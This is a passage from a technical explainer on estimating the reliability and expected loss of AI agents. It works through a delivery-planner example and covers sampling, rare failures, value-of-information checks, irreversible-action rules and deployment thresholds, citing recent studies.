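$$\hat r=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_{i=1}^{M_k}\bar L_{ki},\qquad \hat r\pm1.96\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2 s_k^2}{M_k}},$$

where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the task averages in group $k$.

Unfinished runs are common, so they need to be assigned a loss. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of combinations of agent set-up and task finished in some repeated runs but not in others. Dropping the unfinished runs would make an agent that often gives up look more reliable than it is.

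The shares $w_k$ are usually the hardest part to estimate. The depot can count high-demand nights in its records, but a year of records still leaves the 10% share uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, which moves planner C's expected loss by about 0.7. A general-purpose language model has far more kinds of task to count. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists users' intentions, languages, earlier conversations and retrieved documents among the things that vary, and notes that privacy rules and selective feedback leave gaps in the logs. Accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user with four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see 84% accuracy, and a user with the opposite mix would see 62%.

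### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on each of 100 tasks. It is tempting to treat the results as 1,000 independent trials. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why this can be wrong. If task $i$ has a success probability $\rho_i$, and these probabilities have a variance of $\tau^2$ across tasks, then the average success rate over $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each has the variance

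$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho_i(1-\rho_i)]}{N}\right).$$

More runs per task shrink only the second term. The steady agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks, while the erratic one has a 10% chance of failing any task. For the erratic agent, $\tau^2$ is zero and the standard error (the typical chance error in the average) is 0.95 percentage points, as it would be with 1,000 separate tasks. For the steady agent, the second term is zero and the standard error is 3 points, the same as with one run per task, so nine tenths of the runs added no information about its success rate.

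Real agents can be closer to the steady one. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. Treating the 512 runs in one session as separate tasks gives a standard error of 1.75 points. The formula above gives about 3.0 points for new tasks of the same kind, and unlimited runs on the same 128 tasks would lower that only to about 2.8. Repeated runs are still needed to tell a steady agent from an erratic one, but to estimate an average, an evaluator with a fixed budget should generally spend it on new tasks.

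The gap can be much larger when tasks are few. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used 267 runs on only nine substances to test a system that reads the official hazard warnings for chemicals. They put the effective number of trials between 9 and 267. They estimated the system's failure rate at 3.6% to 6.2% when they treated every run as independent, and at 4.8% to 40.7% when they counted each substance once.

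Runs can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that runs launched in one batch share servers and may be affected by the same server faults. Spreading the repeats over several days reduces this problem.

### How many nights does the depot need?

Planner C loses 5 on 17% of nights, 100 on 2% and nothing on the rest. The average squared loss is 0.17 × 25 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 204.25. Subtracting the square of the mean, 2.85², leaves a variance of about 196 and a standard deviation of about 14. To estimate the mean to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, the depot needs

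$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times14}{0.5}\right)^2\approx3{,}000$$

nights, or more than eight years. Nearly all of the variance comes from the shortages, so the precision depends mostly on how many of those the test happens to include. Showing only that planner C is better than planner B is easier, because their expected losses differ by 2.15. About 450 nights would usually be enough.

When most of the loss comes from rare events, a short test that misses them produces an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. Over 30 nights, planner C has a 55% chance of causing no shortage. The depot would then typically measure a loss of about 0.9 a night and, since the results would hardly vary, calculate an interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5, far below the true figure of 2.85.

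### What a clean test can show

If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean test is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, a failure rate of about 1% is still possible, according to an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Robot experiments are often much smaller. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that 20 clean trials allow a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and 50 allow up to 5.8%. Tests for harmful text from language models use more trials, but the failures they are meant to detect are rarer. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing the 520-prompt AdvBench test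 with no harmful answers.

Now suppose the depot fears an accident that would cost 1,000,000, perhaps because the planner sends an overloaded van down a steep road. At a probability of 1 in 100,000 a night, the accident adds 10 to the expected loss, more than three times planner C's 2.85. A test of 3,000 nights has a 97% chance of missing it. To support the claim that the accident is no more common than 1 in 100,000, the depot needs

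$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00001)}\approx300{,}000$$

clean nights, which is about 820 years. If one accident happens during the test, the number rises to about 474,000. As *CORE-RL* (2026) notes for trained control policies, the number of trials grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit that the test is supposed to confirm.

The rule also assumes that every failure is noticed. Medicine has the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the depot's checks catch only half of all failures, the failure rate could be as high as 2%, instead of 1%, after 300 trials with no detected failures.

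### Getting by with fewer trials

Evaluators can save trials by testing difficult cases more often than they occur, then correcting for this in the average. The depot can replay past nights, mostly ones that had high demand. With about 300 high-demand nights and 110 normal ones, and their average losses weighted by 10% and 90%, it can estimate planner C's loss to within 0.5 using 410 nights instead of 3,000. The saving can be far greater for rare failures. If the accident can happen only on icy nights, and 1 night in 1,000 is icy, the depot has to show that the planner fails on no more than 1% of icy nights, which takes about 300 trials without a failure.

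Both results depend on the weights. If 15% of nights actually have high demand, planner C loses about 4 a night, and more replays with the old weights will never reveal this. The calculation for icy nights also assumes that the accident cannot happen in other weather.

Without the correction, a stress test finds faults but doesn't measure how often they would cause failures in use. Zhao illustrates this with a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure about once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

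Simulation can supply 300,000 nights in an afternoon, but this assumes that the simulator reproduces whatever causes the failures, and its designers are least likely to have included the rarest causes. A depot can check whether simulated and real nights have similar shortage rates, but it cannot check the simulated accident rate this way.

Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of new trials needed. Suppose the same planner has already run for 200,000 clean nights at other depots. The depot needs 100,000 more clean nights if those are as informative as local ones, or 200,000 more if each is worth half a local night. Bayesian statistics can express such a judgement as a *prior*, here a starting belief about the failure rate that new results update. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues,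 2025) uses a set of priors and reports the range of answers, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the starting belief.

Finally, evaluators can test the parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole. Suppose an accident requires both a dangerous plan and a separate check that misses it. If each happens at most once in 316 opportunities, and the two are independent, accidents happen at most once in 100,000 nights. About 950 trials of each part without a failure would support this, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. But if the check runs on the same language model as the planner, it may miss the very plans that the planner gets wrong. In the worst case it misses all of them, and the limit returns to 1 in 316.

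Tunctürk and colleagues built an estimate of this kind for their hazard-warning system, in which three models read the same page and a voting program keeps each warning that most of them report. With $\theta_V$ as the probability that the voting program fails and $\Phi$ as the probability that at least two models do, the system's failure probability is

$$\theta_V+(1-\theta_V)\,\Phi.$$

The failure rate predicted from separate tests of the models was 3.6% to 6.2%, and the rate estimated from the votes themselves was 1.2% to 5.0%. The ranges overlap, but both come from the same runs, so the overlap doesn't test the prediction on new cases. The formula also shows where adding models stops helping. If the voting program failed 5% of the time, the three models together would be hardly better than the second-best model alone.

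### Joining the task distribution to robustness tests

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine several of these ideas to estimate the probability that a classifier, such as the part of a robot that recognises objects, will get its next input wrong. They base the estimate on how often each kind of input occurs in use and how often the classifier errs when an input changes slightly.

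1. They divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the size, they find the shortest distance between two examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that.
2. From data collected in use, they estimate the probability $\text{Op}_i$ that the next input falls in cell $i$. The operational profile enters here.
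3. They try random inputs from each cell and record the share $\lambda_i$ that the classifier gets wrong.
4. They add up the cells, carrying along the uncertainty in both estimates:

$$\lambda=\sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

In the simplest example, the inputs are points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier's error rate is 0.30% if every cell counts equally and 0.49% if each cell is weighted by how often inputs fall in it. The weighted rate is higher because the errors cluster along the boundary between the two labels, where inputs are also most common.

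On a separate test set, the same classifier had an error rate of 1.8%. If that set represents real use, its error rate estimates the same quantity as $\lambda$, so a gap this large needs explaining. The group attributes it to the classifier's robustness. The gap could also arise because the method takes the classifier's own majority answer as correct for any cell without data, so a cell where the classifier is always wrong counts as error-free.

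Photographs have too many possible cells to test, so the group compresses each image to a few numbers, estimates the frequencies from those, and tests a random sample of cells. They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. A fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into large ones, linked a misrecognised object to the vehicle coming too close to it. Engineers can use such a tree to turn a limit on near-collisions into a limit on misrecognition. In a test with a real ground vehicle, training the classifier to resist small disturbances cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The group warns that this kind of trade-off can make a system less reliable overall.

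For a planning agent, replacing $\lambda_i$ with the average loss in the cell turns the sum into an expected loss. A cell at the depot might be a snowy Friday with a quiet forecast, and the small changes might be a reworded order or a reshuffled list of stops. The method assumes that its data represent real use and that successive inputs are independent. Both assumptions are harder to defend for agents than for classifiers, the second because an agent's own actions determine many of its later inputs.

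Later work has extended the method to language models but kept that second assumption. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate the chance that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. Their estimate for one kind of task also draws on results from related kinds, so results on Python programming affect the estimate for C++. But they require every task to start in a fresh session, and state that agents with memory or tools need a different approach. Zhao, who worked on both studies, proposes to replace small changes in pixels with the different wordings that real users give the same request, and to model how one turn of a conversation affects the next. Nobody has yet validated the whole of this research plan.

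### What can make the estimate wrong

More trials narrow the interval but do not correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Milletarì and Kundu make this point about the task mix, and it also applies to the version of the agent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested, so a new prompt, model, tool or permission means retesting whatever it affects. If the depot's supplier updates the planner twice a year, no version runs for much more than 180 nights. Even 180 nights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 1.6%. Users may also not know about an update if they access a model through a general name that does not fix a dated version, as Tunctürk and colleagues did for two of their three models.

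Answer keys can be wrong too. The 24 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues excluded from τ-bench had faulty answers or ambiguous instructions, so a perfect agent could have scored as low as 52% on the full set. Excluding these tasks generally raised the agents' accuracy. It also improved their calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

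Judging how bad a failure was is harder than judging whether the task succeeded, and evaluators often leave it to a language model. Suppose such a judge reads the depot's logs. If it overlooks 10% of the shortages, planner C's estimated loss falls from 2.85 to 2.65. If it instead reports a shortage on 2% of the nights that had none, the estimate jumps to about 4.8. False reports do more damage here because there are 49 nights without a shortage for each night with one. People can grade a random sample of the same logs to measure both error rates. If the judge misses a share $m$ of real shortages and reports false ones on a share $f$ of other nights, then

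$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{1-m-f}.$$

A second AI judge is a poor substitute for this check because, as Zhao points out, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

Incident reports have a different gap, since they rarely include how much the systems were used. Pan, Hong and Xie show the effect of this omission with data on self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Operators there must report both their mileage and every *disengagement*, when a car leaves autonomous mode.

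| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. That rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied twice as much as independent events would, and after allowing for this, the trend could not be distinguished from zero. The table also provides little information about losses, because it counts disengagements rather than crashes. For AI agents, including the kind that deleted live databases, there is usually no equivalent of mileage from which to calculate a rate.

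### Do agents have a failure rate to estimate?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons for their doubts about applying the engineering definition of reliability to language-model agents. First, it is unclear what counts as a failure, because an agent may reach the right result by unsafe steps, or produce something that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule. Second, there is no fixed distribution of tasks to average over, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed. Third, the operating conditions keep changing with software, data and users' habits. Rabanser and colleagues note that software engineers also began by counting defects, before they had formal models, and they want measurement and formal definitions to develop together.

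This argument is strongest for a general-purpose agent sold to any customer. It is weaker for a depot's planner, because the depot's staff know what counts as a shortage, have records of past nights and can say which routes the planner covers.

The programme that Pan, Hong and Xie published in September 2026 addresses these matters by having each operator settle them for one system. Before giving an agent more autonomy, the operator writes down what counts as a failure, the conditions the reliability claim covers and the evidence for it. Failures include unauthorised actions and correct answers reached through unsound reasoning, but stopping to ask for help counts as a success. Testing starts under typical conditions and moves on to *accelerated* tests, which increase the number of tasks, corrupt the inputs or make the surroundings worse. Once the agent is in use, the operator logs every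 failure and the amount of work done, in task-hours or tool calls. The operator also treats each retraining or rule change as a repair and measures its effect on the failure rate.

The programme leaves some hard choices open, such as how much loss to assign when unsound reasoning counts as a failure but the answer is right. It also depends on records that barely exist. The authors know of no collection of agent failures in real use that also records how much the agents were used, and their own worked examples come from self-driving cars and an image classifier.

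## When should a planning agent act, check first or hand over to a person?

An agent's expected loss is an average over many tasks, but a running agent makes one decision at a time. It can often find out more before it acts. On any evening, the depot's planner could phone the shops and ask how much they expect to sell. A call takes a dispatcher's time, so it isn't always worthwhile.

### What a check is worth

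Suppose that a call always reveals the true demand. After an alarm, the planner's best choice without a call is to send the extra delivery, for a loss of 5. With a call, it sends the delivery only if demand is high. The chance of that is 47%, so the expected loss falls to 0.47 × 5, or about 2.35, and the call is worth about 2.65. After a quiet forecast, the best choice without a call is to send nothing, for an expected loss of about 2.41. A call reduces this to 0.024 × 5, or 0.12, so it is worth about 2.29.

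The planner should call whenever a call is expected to prevent more loss than it adds. It should call every night if a call adds 2 to the loss, only after an alarm if a call adds 2.5, and never if a call adds 3.

The same reasoning works for checks that may be wrong or incomplete. If the agent has seen $o$ and the check can give various answers $y$, the *value of information* is

$$\text{VoI}=\min_a\rho(a\mid o)-\sum_y P(y\mid o)\,\min_a\rho(a\mid o,y),$$

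which is the expected loss of acting now minus the expected loss of acting after the answer. The agent should check when this exceeds the cost of checking. Like any extra information, an answer cannot raise the lowest attainable loss, so its value is never negative.

Similarly, the agent should hand a decision over to a person when that person's expected loss, plus the cost of their time and the delay, is lower than the agent's own expected loss. For example, a dispatcher might improve on planner C if they have heard about a street festival, but cannot if they know only the forecast.

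### Why stated confidence does not settle the matter

Checking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a threshold is a common shortcut, but it ignores how much a mistake would cost. With a threshold of 90%, planner C would check after every alarm, when it is right only 47% of the time, and never after a quiet forecast, even though the two calls are worth nearly the same. If a shortage cost 200 instead of 100, the call after a quiet forecast would be worth 4.70 and the call after an alarm would still be worth only 2.65, but the planner's confidence would not change.

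The value of a check also depends on whether the answer could change the decision. Suppose the planner can get a second, independent forecast instead of phoning. After a quiet first forecast, this is worth about 1.34, because an alarm from the second would raise the chance of high demand to 16% and justify a delivery. After a first alarm, when the planner is least confident, the second forecast is worth nothing, because the planner sends the delivery whether the chance of high demand becomes 88% or 16%.

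In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models estimated the value of each possible question to a user by predicting the answers and how each would change the model's beliefs. The agent asked a question only if its value exceeded a fixed penalty. When a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, the agent kept asking about the diagnosis after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The best confidence threshold fell from 90% to 50% as the penalty per question increased.

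The agent did worse when the penalty for asking a question was very high. At the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, asking only questions whose expected benefit exceeds the penalty cannot lower the expected score, so the model had probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

Current agents are also poor at identifying which facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles. They withheld some facts that only a simulated operator knew. For example, one driver might have to return by 10:00. The operator answered only questions about a specific person or thing, so an agent learned nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

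For each missing fact, the researchers calculated a *regret*, the loss that even the safest plan could incur if the agent didn't know whether the fact was true. Regret is a worst-case counterpart to the value of information and can be calculated without probabilities. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the profit but left the best recipe unchanged, so its regret was zero. The true price of maltose changed the best recipe, and its regret was 0.093.

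The models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan, and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that did not. On 58% of the tasks, the strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, still produced a first plan that could not work, although it planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts from the start. On one group of large tasks, it asked about 11 questions per task and learned only 37% of what it needed, so the problem was not that it asked too few.

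### Actions that cannot be undone

Some mistakes do so much damage that checking every time may be sensible. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A language model plans the work, and a separate program, the executor, decides whether to carry out each step. Two actions are irreversible: removing a module from a live power unit, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which locks it in place.

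The executor allows a reversible action unless a measurement shows that one of the action's preconditions is false. It allows an irreversible action only if measurements show that every precondition is true. The base's inventory record and the language model's own claims don't count as measurements.

Huang and colleagues ran the full system 165 times in a physics simulation. They also ran 254,000 faster trials in a simplified simulation, where a search program replaced the language model. The table compares their rule with two others. The times and completed missions come from 27 full runs per rule, and the hazardous actions from 21,000 trials per rule in which every sensor reading was correct.

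| When the rover must check | Missions completed | Median time | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before irreversible actions | 25 of 27 | 991 s | 0% |
| Before every action | 25 of 27 | 1,098 s | 0% |
| Never | 24 of 27 | 801 s | 7% |

In the 58 full runs with the new rule, the language model proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more premature proposals. The executor blocked all 23. Under the rule that never required a check, the rover carried out all 21 premature proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight, it handed over cargo at an occupied stand and the cargo ended up on the ground.

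Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much checking any equally strict policy needs. Suppose the planner proposes a handover before the rover has confirmed which item it is carrying and whether the stand is free. Let $U$ be the set of unconfirmed preconditions. A policy that acts only on confirmed facts has to settle everything in $U$ first, and only a measurement or the observed result of another action can do that. Whatever the rover does in the meantime must therefore include steps $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$ that together settle $U$, and these cannot take less time than the quickest such set:

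$$c_{\min}(U,t)=\min_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k\text{ settle }U}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}c(\sigma_i).$$

Here $c(\sigma_i)$ is the time a step takes, $t$ is the current time, and each step must start before its deadline. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds. Asking Earth for permission to remove a live module takes 308.5 seconds, and the reply must arrive before Earth drops below the horizon. If no sequence of steps meets the deadlines, no policy of this kind can take the action, and the rover stops.

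The executor reached the lower limit in 17 of 19 cases, each time with a single 5.7-second reading. But the limit covers only the checks. In one mission, the rover had already picked up the cargo when it needed to read the plate. Putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes.

Even when every inventory entry was false, the rover took no hazardous action, although the median number of planning rounds rose from four to eight. Sensor errors are more dangerous because the executor relies on its measurements. The rover took no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with up to 2% of readings wrong, but it did in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5% and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. In the full runs, about 0.7% of readings were wrong. The trials treated sensor errors as independent, but on the Moon long shadows could spoil many readings at once.

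This rule requires a check however unlikely the danger. If losing a load would set the mission back ten hours, a 5.7-second reading that prevents the loss is worthwhile when the chance of an occupied stand is above about 1 in 6,300, a threshold that is easily met. A 308.5-second request that prevents an equal loss is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 1 in 117. The strict rule needs no probability estimates and comes close to minimising expected loss when checks are quick, but it can waste time when they are slow.

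### Setting a limit on risky choices

A robot crossing rough ground can never be certain of success, so it has to accept some risk. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) simulated four-legged and humanoid robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. On each mission, a robot could take one of three routes or decline and ask for help. A route counted as feasible if the robot's measured chance of completing it was at least 70%. The loss was the share of all missions on which the robot chose an infeasible route, so declining did not add to it.

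Each robot first made two short test walks on easier ground. For the four-legged robots, these walks were about as good as four trials on every hazard at predicting which hazards a robot could cross. The full trials took 36 walks and caused about 17 falls per robot, compared with 0.05 for the two test walks. A check can itself do damage, so the expected loss from checking should include that damage.

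The planner took the fastest route that looked feasible by a safety margin. To choose the margin, Iqbal and Kumar used a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The method has five steps.

1. Set a limit $\alpha$ on the expected loss, here 5%, and list the possible margins. The widest makes the robot decline every mission, so its loss is zero.
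2. Try every margin on $n=100$ damaged robots that played no part in building the model, and record each robot's loss.
3. Replace each loss with the highest loss that the same robot had at that margin or any wider one. This is necessary because a wider margin can make the robot switch to another route that turns out to be infeasible. The adjusted loss $\tilde L_i(\lambda)$ of robot $i$ can then never rise as the margin $\lambda$ widens.
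4. Choose the smallest margin for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde L_i(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

5. Use that margin for the next robot.

With 100 robots and a limit of 5%, their average adjusted loss can be at most 4.05%. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next robot's loss, which is unknown but cannot exceed 1. If we knew that loss, we could pick the smallest margin at which the average over all 101 robots was at most 5%. Since any of the 101 was equally likely to be the new one, the new robot's expected loss would also be at most 5%. The formula uses the maximum loss of 1 for the new robot, so it never gives a smaller margin than that. A wider margin cannot raise the adjusted loss, so the 5% limit still holds.

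The guarantee holds only if the new robot comes from the same population as the test robots and faces the same mix of missions. It is also an average over possible sets of test robots. With one set, the humanoids chose an infeasible route on 5.8% of missions. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method from expected loss to CVaR under the same assumptions.

Iqbal and Kumar compared planners that received different information from the learned model. These are the results at the 5% limit.

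| Robot | What the model tells the planner | Infeasible choices | Declined missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Which route to take | 3.5% | 31.8% |
| Four-legged | Whether each route is feasible | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| Four-legged | The chance of success on each terrain | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Humanoid | Which route to take | 4.5% | 56.6% |
| Humanoid | Whether each route is feasible | 4.5% | 34.9% |
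| Humanoid | The chance of success on each terrain | 4.1% | 36.4% |

A planner that receives only a recommended route has to accept it or decline the mission, whereas a planner that receives a prediction for every route can switch to a safer route. Penalising infeasible routes during training made up much of the difference, but the best penalty changed with the limit. The researchers assembled the routes from separately recorded stretches, so no robot walked a whole route.

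### The cost of doing nothing

A robot that declined every mission would have zero loss and beat every planner in the table. Iqbal and Kumar point this out, so they compare planners by how many missions they keep. Another solution is to include declined missions in the loss.

Suppose an infeasible choice has a loss of 1 and a declined mission has a loss of $d$. For the humanoids with terrain predictions, the expected loss is $0.041+0.364d$ at the 5% limit. Without the limit, the same planner makes more infeasible choices but declines fewer missions, and its expected loss is $0.135+0.160d$. The limit reduces the humanoids' expected loss only if $d$ is below about 0.46. It reduces the four-legged robots' expected loss for any $d$ up to about 1.5, because they decline few extra missions to meet it. Declining every mission is better than using the humanoids' planner with the limit only if $d$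 is below about 0.06.

Refusing to act can also do direct harm. If the depot's planner stops after an alarm and waits for a dispatcher who never answers, no extra delivery goes out, and the expected loss is 47. Huang and colleagues' Moon tests also included conventional flight software, which follows procedures written in advance. It stopped and waited for new instructions in all 14 runs with faults or obstacles that its procedures did not cover. The language-model planner, with its executor, completed 20 of 21 such runs.

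### Keeping beliefs outside the language model

The value-of-information rule requires some part of the system to keep track of what is probably true. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the orchestration layer should do this. This is the program that decides which language model or tool to use next, when to stop and when to ask a person. They want it to hold explicit beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The language models inside the system can stay as they are.

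They give two main reasons for not leaving the job to the language models. A model's next-word probabilities do not measure its uncertainty about the task, because the probability can be spread over several ways of phrasing the same answer. Language models also often revise their predictions in ways inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

In one of their examples, the system tracks the probability that a piece of code will pass its tests. If $r(y)$ is its current belief in outcome $y$ and source $i$ reports $z$, the new belief is

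$$r_{\text{new}}(y)\propto r(y)\,p_i(z\mid y)^{\alpha_i}.$$

Here $p_i(z\mid y)$ is the probability that source $i$ gives report $z$ when the outcome is $y$. Developers can estimate it from past tasks. The exponent $\alpha_i$ reduces the influence of sources that are unreliable or that repeat each other.

Counting the same evidence twice can lead a planner to skip a check worth making. Suppose the depot buys a second forecast that copies the first, and the planner treats the two as independent. After two quiet forecasts, it puts the chance of high demand at 0.5% instead of 2.4%, and it values a phone call at about 0.5 instead of 2.29. If a call costs 1, the planner wrongly decides not to phone. Giving the copy an exponent of zero would prevent this.

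Papamarkou and colleagues accept that fixed workflows and well-written prompts work well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence so far that lacking explicit beliefs holds agents back. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning, can also produce good decisions without explicit beliefs. Papamarkou and colleagues expect these beliefs to matter more as tasks become longer and mistakes more serious. Their own examples are sketches, not finished systems.

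### Poor probabilities, unknown costs and limited time

The proposal depends on accurate probability estimates, which language models often fail to provide. An agent that overestimates its chance of success will check too rarely. Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that coding agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all overestimated their success rates, which were between 22% and 35%.

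Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models respond to the stakes. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer scored 0. With confidence $c$, answering is worthwhile if $c-(1-c)\lambda\ge0$, or

$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. But the models kept answering almost every question, however high the penalty. They may still take some account of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was much less likely to decline a question if it had earlier been confident of the answer.

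Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the model, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, which supports making the decision outside the model. But all ten scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The decision rule was correct, but it relied on confidence figures that were too high. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend correcting such figures against recorded outcomes before using them.

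The costs may be just as uncertain. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, although a tenth question probably annoys a user more than the first. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest treating costs as unknown and learning them from feedback. Often a rough range is enough, as it was for choosing between the depot's planners. If a shortage costs between 50 and 150, a call after a quiet forecast is worth between about 1.1 and 3.5. Wherever the shortage cost falls in that range, a call is worth making if it costs 1 but not if it costs 4.

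Computing time also limits this calculation, because an exact version must consider every sequence of checks the agent might make. Papamarkou and colleagues accept approximations that consider only the next check. These can miss facts that matter only in combination. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a 25-minute limit on each ride had a regret of zero by itself but 0.141 once the agent knew the other hidden facts.

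Estimating the agent's uncertainty also takes computing time. Repeating each step many times and measuring how much the model's answers vary is one way to do it, but this takes too much computation for long tasks. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, in which a small model reads the agent's output once and estimates whether its next action will work. This reduced the rate of failed code executions by 6 to 8 percentage points and token use by 14 to 19%.

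*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) applies the position paper's proposal to six language models and nine coding benchmarks. Its controller can run a cheap check, have the code rewritten, run a full test or stop. A correct solution is worth 100, so a full test that costs 90 is worthwhile only if the code has more than a 90% chance of passing. If the test costs 5, the chance only has to be above 5%.

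A single confidence threshold cannot replace this controller, because the best response to low confidence depends on what the agent has already tried. If the agent has not run any checks, one that uses few resources may be the best next step. Once the code has failed a public test, another check may add little, and rewriting the code is better.

The controller helped most when full tests used a lot of resources, first attempts usually failed, and the lighter checks were informative but imperfect. Simple rules were better when full tests used few resources, when the code was probably right already, or when public tests predicted the final result well. Planning several steps ahead was better than looking one step ahead only when rewriting was likely enough to fix the code.

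## When is an agent reliable enough to put into service?

An agent is reliable enough to put into service if the expected loss with it, including the cost of running and supervising it, is lower than the expected loss from the way the organisation already does the work. An agent makes the same kind of comparison when it decides whether a single check is worthwhile.

Suppose the depot has been sending an extra delivery every night, as planner B does, for a loss of 5 a night. Switching to planner C would reduce the average loss to 2.85, saving 2.15 a night, or about 785 a year. If only the average matters, that is the most the depot should pay each year for the change, including software, staff training and supervision. A more cautious depot should pay less, because in the worst 5% of years planner C saves an average of only about 185.

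Using a fixed accuracy threshold would lead to worse decisions. A threshold of 90% would rule out planner C and could allow planner A, which would double the depot's present loss. No single threshold would suit every depot, because the gain depends on what the planner replaces. A depot that never sends extra deliveries loses 10 a night and would reduce that loss by 7.15 with planner C, while a depot whose dispatcher already follows the forecast would save only the dispatcher's time.

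The depot that sends a delivery every night could also save 2.15 by telling its dispatcher to follow the forecast. It should therefore compare the agent with the best available alternative, which may be better than what it does now.

Running costs also increase the evidence the depot needs. If planner C costs 1 a night to run, the saving shrinks to 1.15, and confirming it would take about 1,600 nights instead of 450.

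### How often a failure turns into harm

To decide how much supervision to pay for, the depot has to know how much loss the supervision would prevent. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss per decision, $r$, into three factors:

$$r=f\,h(A)\,s.$$

Here $f$ is the chance that the system fails, $h(A)$ is the chance that a failure causes harm before anyone stops it, given a level of automation $A$ from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the average severity of the harm. Better models lower $f$, while approval steps, alarms and stop buttons lower $h(A)$. Because the factors multiply, halving either $f$ or $h(A)$ halves the expected loss, so an organisation should start with whichever is cheaper to halve.

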